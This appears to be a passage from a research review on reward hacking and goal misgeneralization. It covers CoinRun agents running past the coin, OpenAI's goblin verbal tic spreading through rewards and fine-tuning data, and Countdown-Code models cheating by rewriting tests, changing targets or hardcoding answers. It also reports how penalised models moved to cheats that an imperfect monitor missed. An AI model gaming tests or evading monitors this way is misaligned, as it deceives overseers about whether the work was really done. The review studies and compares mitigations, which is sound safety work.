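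Another approach is to train the model so that the exploiting can be removed later. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes training a model with a separate add-on meant to absorb what it learns about exploiting. With the add-on in place, the model cheated by writing trivial tests in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the add-on, the exploit rate was close to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the original model on a version of the task without the flaw. The method doesn't work on a model already trained in the ordinary way, because that model has no separate part to delete.

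Developers can also train a new model from scratch with the corrected reward, which is how *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested its repairs. A new model cannot inherit a tendency from the old one, but a repaired reward can still have flaws. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

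If developers patch a flaw without retraining the model, a low exploit rate afterwards may mean only that the model has lost the opportunity. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured this effect in models that could use software tools. Making the test environment more secure cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%. The researchers had not retrained the models, so any tendency the models had to exploit flaws was unchanged.

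To find out whether retraining has removed the tendency, researchers would need to reopen the flaw, offer the model exploits it has not seen before, and test it on tasks other than coding. The LeetCode experiment varied the name of the test function but did not include these checks. Researchers would also need a comparison model that never trained with the flaw, because ordinary training can change exploit rates too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports on two models given standard coding RL on tasks that nobody had deliberately made exploitable. Exploit rates fell in both models on one coding test, but one model's rate rose from 23% to 30% on another test, School of Reward Hacks.

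## A proxy goal in CoinRun and the training that corrects it

The exploit in the LeetCode experiment received high scores, so developers could fix it by correcting the grading. The reward in CoinRun was already correct in every level, so the agent's proxy goal had to be corrected by changing the levels instead.

### The experiment

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. They trained it on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

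Once the agent could finish these levels reliably, the researchers moved the coin to random places within reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

The agent picked up many coins by accident because they often lay in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that its agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Better dodging could explain the difference. Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment and found that their agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible.

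"Run to the end" is only a guess at what the agent had learned. It could have been heading for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward, gave its highest predictions near the wall, and the coin's presence made no clear difference to them. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies, so correcting the critic alone might not correct the behaviour.

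### Why changing the reward could not help

Doubling the points for the coin would also have doubled the score for running right. A penalty for passing the coin without taking it would never have applied in training, because the coin was at the very end of each level.

Langosco and colleagues point out that an exploit scores highly on the reward used in training, whereas an agent that pursues a proxy goal in a new situation scores poorly on it. Developers can therefore score bad behaviour with the original reward to help diagnose its cause. A high score means the reward needs correcting, while a low score may mean that training lacked situations of that kind. A low score does not rule out an earlier reward flaw, though, because a tendency that has spread from a flawed reward can also score badly in tasks that don't reward it.

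### Moving the coin during training

Langosco and colleagues then trained several agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the training levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced this further. Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere in the level.

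This works because running right and going to the coin no longer always earn the same reward. When the coin lies at the end, both strategies earn 10 points, so training can settle on whichever is easier to learn. When the coin lies on a ledge halfway along, an attempt that reaches it earns 10 points and one that runs past earns nothing. Across many such levels, moving right succeeds only sometimes, while moving towards the coin succeeds much more consistently, so the agent earns more by responding to where the coin is. Going to the coin also works in the ordinary levels, so training on those doesn't undo what the agent has learned.

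An agent that runs right and an agent that aims for the coin can earn nearly the same average reward. Suppose the first hits 59% of moved coins and the second always gets the coin. If 2% of levels have a moved coin, the first averages 9.92 points and the second averages 10. Such a small difference could be enough to correct the proxy goal in CoinRun, but it may not be enough in other cases.

### Varying the right feature

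The original CoinRun levels had different layouts, enemies and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Designers have to sufficiently vary the feature that the proxy depends on, in this case the coin's position.

How much the goal's location must vary in training to correct the proxy depends on the task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner, then trained others with the cheese placed at random in progressively larger regions around that corner. Mice trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

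The right feature can also be hard to guess. The shield-collecting agent described earlier needed longer episodes, which have no obvious connection to shields. In another example, Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknown variables, in which the computer asked for each value and then gave the answer. Gopher also handled one or three unknowns correctly. But when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions said to answer once all the values were known. The examples were in a prompt, not in training data, but they left the same kind of gap. A designer who had tested one, two and three unknowns would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

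### Choosing levels by regret

If designers can't guess the right feature, a training program might find it by looking for levels where the agent does badly. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied this approach in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall short on the true goal.

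Ordinary training can provably fail when there are few distinguishing levels, meaning levels where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour. If the reward is scaled so that each level is worth between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others. Its average loss is therefore at most α, the share of distinguishing levels. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible average reward, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at this agent, which has the wrong goal. The proof doesn't establish that training will stop there.

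The alternative is to select levels by regret, which is the best score achievable in a level minus the agent's score. If a mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there but high when reachable cheese is elsewhere. A program that selects for high regret will therefore favour levels where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour, even if the proxy hasn't been identified. Selecting for low scores alone would work less well, because the program could fill training with mazes where walls make the cheese unreachable. Regret is zero in those mazes, since no agent could do better.

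In theory, an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum will also have an average score within ε of the best possible, however the mix of levels changes after training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how close current methods come in three maze games. When they sampled levels at random, agents pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training in two games and about 1% in the third. The original CoinRun experiment tested no share between zero and 2%.

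Regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels than random sampling. In the game where the cheese was usually in a corner, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while random sampling failed. The strongest combination was ACCEL, which keeps high-regret levels and makes edited copies of them, with exact regret scores. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tested, down to one in 100,000.

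Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible score in each level, which is rarely practical. In one game, where the mouse collected keys to open chests, the researchers calculated that score by checking 21,600 possible collection orders per level. The usual substitute is the best score the agent has achieved in the level so far. In this game's distinguishing levels, which had many keys and few chests, agents were unlikely to achieve a high score by chance, so the substitute could make their regret look too low. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling.

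The methods also struggled when distinguishing levels were very rare or absent. One of them could only replay levels it had already seen, and in the main tests ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL could prevent the proxy goal even with no distinguishing levels in the original set. But someone still had to make the right feature, such as the position of the cheese, editable. The reward also has to be reliable in these unusual levels, where designers are least likely to have checked it.

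Regret still appears hard to estimate well. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) found that current estimates were not good enough to identify the most difficult levels or to train programs that generate them. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an argument that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are sparse, as they are in CoinRun, where only the coin gives a reward.

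Some methods instead select levels by how often the agent succeeds. This may avoid the noise, but a method that mostly selects levels the agent sometimes solves could skip levels where a proxy goal makes the agent fail every time.

### Agents that already have the proxy goal

The CoinRun experiments showed that broader training prevented the proxy goal, but did not test whether it could remove one that an agent had already learned. Langosco and colleagues trained a separate agent for each share of moved coins, and each agent saw those coins from the start. Regret-based methods also begin with an untrained agent, although they can respond if it picks up a proxy during training. Developers, however, often need to correct a model that has already been trained, as when they give a language model broad training in good conduct after it has learned to misbehave.

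Training the finished CoinRun agent further with moved coins might correct its goal, since it would earn points in some levels and miss them in others. But it might first have to learn to detect the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. They tested whether agents could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking improved performance, but agents that relied on their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes.

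Shah and colleagues describe an agent that recovered from a proxy goal without any change to its reward. It got a point for each tree it cut down in a small world with at most ten trees, which regrew faster when more were standing. While the agent was unskilled, cutting faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and got almost no reward for a long time. It then learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. Its own cutting had created the shortage of trees that was missing from its earlier training. The recovery depended on trees being able to grow back. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent wiped out the trees and never recovered.

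*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on retraining. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained copies of them on a different object. Afterwards they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. Preferences from the first stage persisted in the same way across 96 agents trained in two stages.

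An old preference could also block a new one. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young offer an explanation using a mathematical model. In a simplified version, an object's value to the agent is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training raises both equally until the total reaches a target, here set to 1.

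| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When the second stage begins, red already accounts for half of the target, so the agent has only the other half to learn, and part of that is also assigned to red. The value of diamonds does not fall, because the second-stage mazes contain none. The agent would still choose a blue diamond over a blue cross. In the real experiments, some features were easier to learn than others, so the values did not divide this neatly.

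When the old object stays in the maze but earns nothing, the full model instead predicts that each update raises the value of the new object's features and lowers the value of the old one's, in proportion to how likely the agent is to choose the old object. As with moving the coin, training corrects the old goal only if the agent can still pursue it and loses reward by doing so.

Brown and Young trained some agents with unrewarded objects present, and a version of the model fitted without those agents predicted their behaviour well. But their analysis of persistent preferences covers only the runs without such objects. They also used small image-processing networks and trained each agent only once. A version of the model that ignored the order of training did almost as well as the full one, so starting with the wrong goal may matter less than having trained on it at all. The missing experiment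 for CoinRun is to take an agent that already runs past the coin, continue training it with the coin moved in a known share of levels, and compare it with an agent trained on the same levels from the start.

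## OpenAI's goblin metaphors after their reward was removed

Brown and Young chose the training their agents received and then looked for its effects, whereas OpenAI had to trace a habit in a product already in use back to its cause. After OpenAI removed the reward behind its models' metaphors about goblins and other creatures, the next model it released used these metaphors more often, but that model's training had begun before anyone knew the cause.

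### Tracing the habit to a reward

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

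Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them clustered among users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This setting added a prompt whose instructions included "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it ((66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5)).

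That ratio reflects more than the effect of training. The prompt asked for playfulness, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games.

OpenAI looked for a cause in training by having its coding agent, Codex, compare the model's answers from reinforcement learning (RL) that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with its answers to the same task that did not. Comparing answers within a task helps because some tasks may both prompt whimsical answers and be easy to score well on. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

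Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured a playful tone in general and made goblins more common as a side effect. Researchers could check by replacing each goblin with a plainer metaphor and scoring the answer again, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. Either way, the reward was flawed, because its designers wanted a playful style and training on it produced a fixation on a few words.

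### Transfer beyond the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers given with the Nerdy prompt, which left the goblins in other answers unexplained. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

This fits the earlier finding that most goblins came from Nerdy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that goblins appear in 0.78% of answers with the Nerdy prompt and 0.01% of answers without it, and that training doubles both rates. The first rises by 0.78 percentage points and the second by only 0.01, so nearly all the extra goblins appear under Nerdy even though the habit has grown by the same proportion without it.

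In the toy model from earlier in the report, the result suggests that the shared term, g, is large. When a behaviour is rare, doubling its rate adds about 0.7 to its log-odds, whatever the starting rate. Equal relative rises therefore mean almost equal rises in log-odds, as if training had raised g and hardly changed a, the term that here would be specific to the Nerdy prompt.

But a cause unrelated to Nerdy could also raise both rates together. For example, another reward in the same training might have favoured colourful language everywhere. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would show whether that reward was the cause, but OpenAI doesn't describe one. OpenAI bases its case for transfer on the audit and the parallel rise, and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

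Word habits in language models are usually harder to trace. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review by Wu, Li and colleagues, covers a study by Juzek and Ward of 21 words that had become unusually common in scientific abstracts. Training on people's preferences plausibly contributed to the models' frequent use of such words, but the mechanism was not established. OpenAI could inspect its own rewards, which outside researchers can rarely do.

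### The model's outputs as training data

A habit can also reach a new model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), if developers use an older model's answers as examples. OpenAI describes this as a feedback loop. Training rewards playful answers, some of which contain a verbal tic, so the model produces the tic more often. Some of its answers then become SFT data, and training on them makes the tic even more likely. OpenAI staff found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data. They also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

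This route could keep a habit going after its reward is removed, because SFT pushes a model to use a phrase about as often as it appears in the training examples. Suppose 1% of an old model's answers mention a goblin, and its answers make up 80% of the examples for the next model. If the other 20% contain no goblins, the next model mentions goblins in about 0.8% of its answers. If each generation supplies examples for the next in the same way, the habit fades slowly.

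Suppose the people or models selecting the examples like lively answers, and so keep answers with a goblin 1.5 times as often as answers without one. The goblin rate then grows by a factor of 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, each generation.

| Starting from 1% of answers | Next model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference for goblins | 0.8% | 0.64% | 0.51% |
| Selection favours goblins | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
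| Selection favours goblins, but a filter removes 90% of them | 0.12% | 0.014% | 0.002% |

All these numbers are invented, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of its SFT data came from models or how many of the examples contained creatures. But they illustrate why removing an RL reward may not be enough, since the examples selected for SFT can still reinforce the metaphors after the reward is gone.

A reviewer who reads the examples one at a time might not notice the problem, because a single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless and perhaps charming. The problem becomes visible only when someone counts how often such phrases appear across many answers. Experiments with cheating on Countdown puzzles test the same route with deliberately contaminated examples.

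### What each repair could reach

OpenAI's first fix was to retire the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4. This removed the setting in which the habit was strongest but did not change the model. If Nerdy's users had then seen goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66% without any retraining. OpenAI attributes a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking's use of creature words to the retirement, but retiring Nerdy could not remove the third of goblin mentions that appeared without it.

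OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins. Closing the flaw in the LeetCode experiment gave correct programs an advantage over exploits, but removing the goblin bonus doesn't put answers with goblins at a disadvantage. They may score exactly as well as answers without them, so a model that already has the habit could keep it through a great deal of further training. A penalty on irrelevant creatures would create pressure against the habit, though OpenAI doesn't mention using one.

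Filtering creature words out of the training data addressed the second route. A word filter works best on words that developers already know about, and the list had grown from two creatures to at least six. Filtering also takes some judgement about context to keep legitimate mentions of frogs, and it can't catch output that reflects the habit without using a listed word. In one possible example, reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looks more like a goblin. A filter for "goblin" would have missed the drawing, though it is very weak evidence of the habit, since language models can draw badly for many reasons.

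When OpenAI began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, employees immediately noticed the goblins. As its last repair, the company added a line to the prompt that Codex gives the model. The line forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

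An instruction like this takes effect at once and needs no retraining, so it is a sensible stopgap for a model that is about to ship. However, it works only when the prompt includes it, and it does not change the model's parameters. OpenAI published a command that removes the lines mentioning goblins from Codex's instructions for GPT-5.5 and starts the program with the rest, so anyone can run the model without the restraint. The instruction may also change little beyond vocabulary. Wu and colleagues warn that lists of banned words can alter a model's wording without changing its judgements.

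OpenAI had used a more thorough remedy for an earlier fault. In 2025 it found that an update to GPT-4o had made the model too ready to validate whatever users told it, a problem that its standard evaluations and preference signals had missed. As Wu and colleagues recount, it went back to the previous version. A rollback removes a learned habit along with everything else the update taught, so it suits a fault that developers can trace to one recent change. The goblin metaphors had become more common from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and possibly began earlier, so returning to a version without them would have meant losing the improvements made over several versions.

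### How much GPT-5.5 can prove

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet OpenAI found that it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its SFT data still contained many of the goblin references. OpenAI had not yet fully repaired the training process, so the increase is not clear evidence that the tendency survived a repair.

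GPT-5.5 launched without Nerdy, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was still active during part of its training. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the rise came from the reward and how much from the examples in the training data. Two more training runs would help, one with the reward removed but the data unfiltered, and one with the reward removed and the data filtered from the start. If goblins stayed common in the first run and were rare in the second, the examples would be the main source.

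More narrowly, the case does show that retiring the feature that had exposed the habit did not keep the habit out of the next model, because it no longer depended on that feature. The case also shows that a habit can spread well beyond the prompt under which training rewarded it, in models used by hundreds of millions of people, not only in a small experiment.

A verbal habit still falls well short of a drive in Steinhardt's sense. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the models mentioned goblins to achieve a goal, or that they argued with users who objected.

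The goblin metaphors are an uncertain guide to whether more serious faults would persist. Using a goblin metaphor loses the model almost no reward, so even the varied training that Steinhardt expects to limit most drives would do little to remove the habit. A harmful tendency might disappear sooner because it would lose reward more often, but training could also reinforce it if it were useful in some tasks.

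Training a model's conversational style can also make it less accurate. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who fine-tuned five language models to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes mattered, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and they agreed with false beliefs more often, especially when users expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks held up, so a developer who checked only the tone and the benchmarks would have missed these problems.

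### GPT-6 and its successors

It remains unclear whether OpenAI's later models still have the habit. *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Altman, the company's chief executive, joked on X that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins", but he was not reporting a measurement.

OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions". Its prompt for suppressing stock phrases lists "delve", "foster", "leverage" and several sentence patterns, but no creatures. OpenAI would probably have included goblins if they had remained as conspicuous as they were in early tests of GPT-5.5. However, the list is only a suggested starting point, and it could easily have omitted goblin metaphors that appeared less often.

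Public discussion supports the same conclusion, but no more strongly. Wu and colleagues surveyed complaints and praise about current models up to 1 October 2026. One user found GPT-6 Astra's prose denser and more tiring than that of earlier models, and a Chinese reviewer found that it repeated explanations in a popular-science text. Wu and colleagues report no rate of creature words for GPT-6, and they searched for general terms such as "verbal tics" and "slop", so they could have missed complaints about goblins. They found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

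Researchers could test this directly at little expense by giving the same prompts to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the GPT-6 models, without any instruction about creatures, and counting the answers that mention creatures. Wu and colleagues propose two measures for any verbal tic: the share of answers that contain it, and the share in which a reader who knows the context judges it unwarranted. The second would distinguish irrelevant mentions of goblins from legitimate mentions of frogs. OpenAI has also published much of the old Nerdy prompt, so researchers could repeat the count with that text added. A low rate in ordinary answers and a high rate under the old prompt would suggest that the habit had become dormant, which researchers could not detect by tracking ordinary use alone. Because the old prompt asks for some playfulness, they would need to compare the result with a model from before GPT-5.1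 or from another developer.

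## Cheating in Countdown puzzles after filtering and penalties

OpenAI's account does not show how much of the goblin habit came from the reward and how much from example answers. *Countdown-Code* describes a small experiment that can separate the two influences. Researchers ran the same reinforcement learning (RL) on three kinds of model: models that had first imitated examples containing a few cheats, a model that had imitated only honest examples, and models that had not imitated any examples.

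### A puzzle with an editable test

In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target, using each number exactly once. The researchers turned this into a coding task with two files. One file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer. The other tests whether the answer uses the right numbers and reaches the target. The model returns both files, so it can fill in the blank honestly or change the test or the puzzle.

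During RL, the model earned its reward when the test it returned passed. The researchers also checked every answer against the original puzzle, but did not use the result in training. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed the returned test but failed the hidden check. Few tasks allow this comparison. Maths problems graded on the final answer give a model little opportunity to cheat, and in large coding projects, checking whether a solution is genuine takes a lot of work.

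The goal of one puzzle was to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left the answer empty and replaced the test with one that always passed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed the target to 175, which it could reach with 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

### Cheats among the example answers

Developers often prepare a model for RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers from a stronger model. The researchers collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, o4-mini had cheated by changing the test when it couldn't solve the puzzle. The RL reward would also fail to catch this behaviour.

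Of eight models that went straight into RL, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then gave the other models SFT on the 15,599 examples before RL. These models still hardly cheated after SFT, so a check at that point would have found little wrong, but several began exploiting the test within 100 steps of RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96.3% of puzzles when it gave its most likely answer, and on 85.0% when the researchers sampled its answers with some randomness.

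A small number of examples can have a large effect because RL reinforces only what a model tries. Training here involved well over 100,000 attempts. To take two invented rates, a model that cheats once in a thousand attempts would give RL more than a hundred cheats to reinforce, while one that cheats once in a million would probably never cheat during training. SFT may have made some models cheat often enough for RL to reinforce the behaviour.

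The examples did not affect every model this way. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated, and the cheating rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To see whether a larger share of cheats would change this, the researchers built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate reached about 80% with all three sets. Two small Qwen models cheated at rates of about 19% and 40% with the 5% set, and 45–52% with the others.

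### Cheating on other coding tests

The researchers next tried the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They showed each model up to three of the tests for a problem and hid the rest. For each program that passed the visible tests, another language model judged whether the model had cheated, for example by copying the expected answers into the code. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of these programs judged to be cheats rose from 3% before any training to 38% after RL. On harder problems from LeetCode, the share reached 14%.

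Training in Countdown had rewarded the model for replacing the test, but in HumanEval it usually left the test alone and wrote a program that fitted only the visible cases. One problem asked for the largest divisor of *n* smaller than *n*. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so the model wrote a program that always returned 1. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit the reward, not one particular technique.

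That conclusion is plausible, but the 38% may overstate the change. It is a share of the programs that passed the visible tests, so it would also rise if the model became worse at honest programming. The HumanEval prompts also closely resembled the Countdown prompts, with the same two files and the same promise of reward for passing. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, an October 2026 study, trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on Countdown and then tried five prompts that were less like the training prompt. The model cheated much more than before training with one of these prompts, but its cheating rate with the other four stayed within about 2 percentage points of the rate before training. The tendency therefore spread to new tasks, but mostly when the prompt resembled the training prompt.

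### Penalties and filtering compared

To reduce the cheating, the Countdown researchers first tried penalties during RL. An honest solution still earned 1 point and a failed attempt 0, but a cheat now earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the size of the penalty. On average, an honest attempt therefore earns more than cheating only if the model's chance of solving the puzzle is above 75% with the smallest penalty, or above 25% with the largest. Larger penalties reduced cheating more, and all three kept it below 20% while the model continued to get better at solving puzzles.

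Telling the model not to touch the test worked faster but harmed its puzzle-solving more. With the stricter of two warnings, the model stopped solving puzzles, and with the milder one it solved only about 40%.

The penalties also reduced cheating on tasks where they had never applied. As the penalty increased, the cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. The remaining 15% is five times the rate before training. This does not establish that a tendency survived a patch, because the researchers applied the penalties during RL, not afterwards to the model that cheated on 96% of puzzles. Some of the remaining cheating could come from the earlier SFT, which raised the rate by itself, and some from the points that cheats still earned.

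Filtering worked better on the puzzles themselves. The researchers removed every cheating example before SFT, then ran RL with the original, flawed reward, which still gave full marks for cheating. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles, more than with any other fix.

But filtering could protect Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only because this model didn't discover the exploit by itself. The two models that learned to cheat without any SFT had no bad examples to remove, so their reward would still need fixing. The researchers report HumanEval results for the penalties but not for the filter, so it is unclear how well the filter prevents cheating on other tasks.

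A penalty needs a detector that runs on every attempt, which in Countdown can simply compare the returned files with the originals. The filter needs a reliable check of whether each example is correct, but that check runs only once. Checking correctness is easy for arithmetic and hard for a large software project.

### One exploit replacing another

A penalty is harder to apply when a monitor catches only some cheats. The gradient-routing study tested this with Qwen3-8B, which cheated in 4.7% of attempts after SFT on the same contaminated examples. The researchers used a monitor that caught every test rewritten to pass automatically but missed all other cheats, such as deleting the part of the test that checks which numbers the answer uses. In the puzzle above, 83 − 10 − 10 − 6 would then pass, although it uses 10 twice and leaves out 96.

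Without a penalty, the model rewrote the test to pass automatically in most attempts. With a penalty, it stopped doing this but deleted the number check in about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6%. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who could measure only the detected cheat would see a rate of zero. The penalised model would even look better than the models from the other standard methods if judged by the reward and the monitor together.

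The same thing happened in a much simpler task. A very small model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor detected every one of these words except "indeed", and after training with a penalty, the model consistently said "indeed".

In Wong and colleagues' LeetCode experiment, models similarly learned exploits that the monitors missed. In the simulated rule systems of *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, by contrast, models often kept the old exploit and changed it only enough to satisfy the wording of the patch. Neither pattern proves that the first exploit left a lasting tendency, since the later cheats still earned reward.

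### Confining the cheating to removable parameters

The researchers' alternative, GRAFT, uses the same imperfect monitor but doesn't let it affect the reward. It builds on *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), which showed how to confine what a network learns from selected data to a chosen part of the network. GRAFT leaves the original model unchanged and adds two small groups of neurons, called adapters, to every layer. The "retain" adapter is meant to learn the task and the "forget" adapter to learn the cheating. Together they add about 0.7% to the size of Qwen3-8B.

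Training then works as follows:

1. The model attempts puzzles with both adapters switched on, and earns the ordinary, flawed reward.
2. If the monitor doesn't flag an attempt, training updates both adapters. If it does, training updates only the forget adapter, with twice the usual strength.
3. Alongside this, the model practises LeetCode problems that it cannot cheat on, with only the retain adapter switched on.
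4. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter.

A model gains nothing by evading this monitor, because flagged and unflagged cheats earn the same reward. Without the double-strength update in step 2, the model would learn flagged cheats more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would act as a mild penalty.

With the forget adapter deleted, the model cheated on 1.6% of Countdown puzzles, less than before RL. When the researchers instead trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts. Deleting parameters is therefore not enough unless training has first steered the cheating into them.

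The researchers compared GRAFT with two other methods that encourage cheating during training and remove the encouragement afterwards. Inoculation prompting puts the encouragement in the prompt, while preventative steering puts it inside the model. For steering, the researchers measured the average difference in internal activity between cheating and honest attempts, added it to the model's activity throughout training, and then removed it. The hope with both methods is that a model already pushed towards cheating has less need to learn it. On Countdown, both reduced cheating without eliminating it, and both produced models that solved fewer puzzles than GRAFT's.

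The same models also took two other coding tests, again with files they could edit. The cheating rates below are totals across the kinds of cheating that the study lists separately.

| Method used in Countdown training | Cheating on HumanEval | Cheating on LeetCode | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before RL) | 1% | 12% | 61% |
| RL without a fix | 29% | 63% | 45% |
| Penalty | 7% | 39% | 71% |
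| Preventative steering | 18% | 43% | 36% |
| Inoculation prompting | 6% | 25% | 61% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1% | 10% | 69% |

The penalised model had completely stopped using the detected cheat in Countdown, but it cheated on LeetCode about three times as often as before RL. It did this mostly by copying expected answers, which isn't possible in Countdown. However, the results varied widely between runs, and this model had still been earning rewards for its undetected cheats.

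GRAFT also had an advantage in this comparison, because its training included honest practice on LeetCode problems. A model trained on those problems alone didn't cheat more than before and scored higher than GRAFT on both tests. But the practice can't be the whole explanation, because a model that had the same practice without the routing of flagged attempts cheated on about 24% of LeetCode problems.

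GRAFT's lead over inoculation prompting disappeared when the researchers made cheating impossible on half of the Countdown puzzles and told the model which ones. The model could earn a reward on those puzzles only through honest work, so it continued to learn the task even if it cheated on all the others.

It is less clear why GRAFT suppresses cheats that the monitor misses. In Countdown, the likely reason is that the model learned the detected cheat first. That cheat already earned full marks, so other cheats offered no further gain and never became common. This explanation depends on the model preferring the detected cheat. In a simple addition task that gave extra reward for including certain words, the GRAFT model cheated about 60% of the time after the words the monitor could detect were swapped with those it could not.

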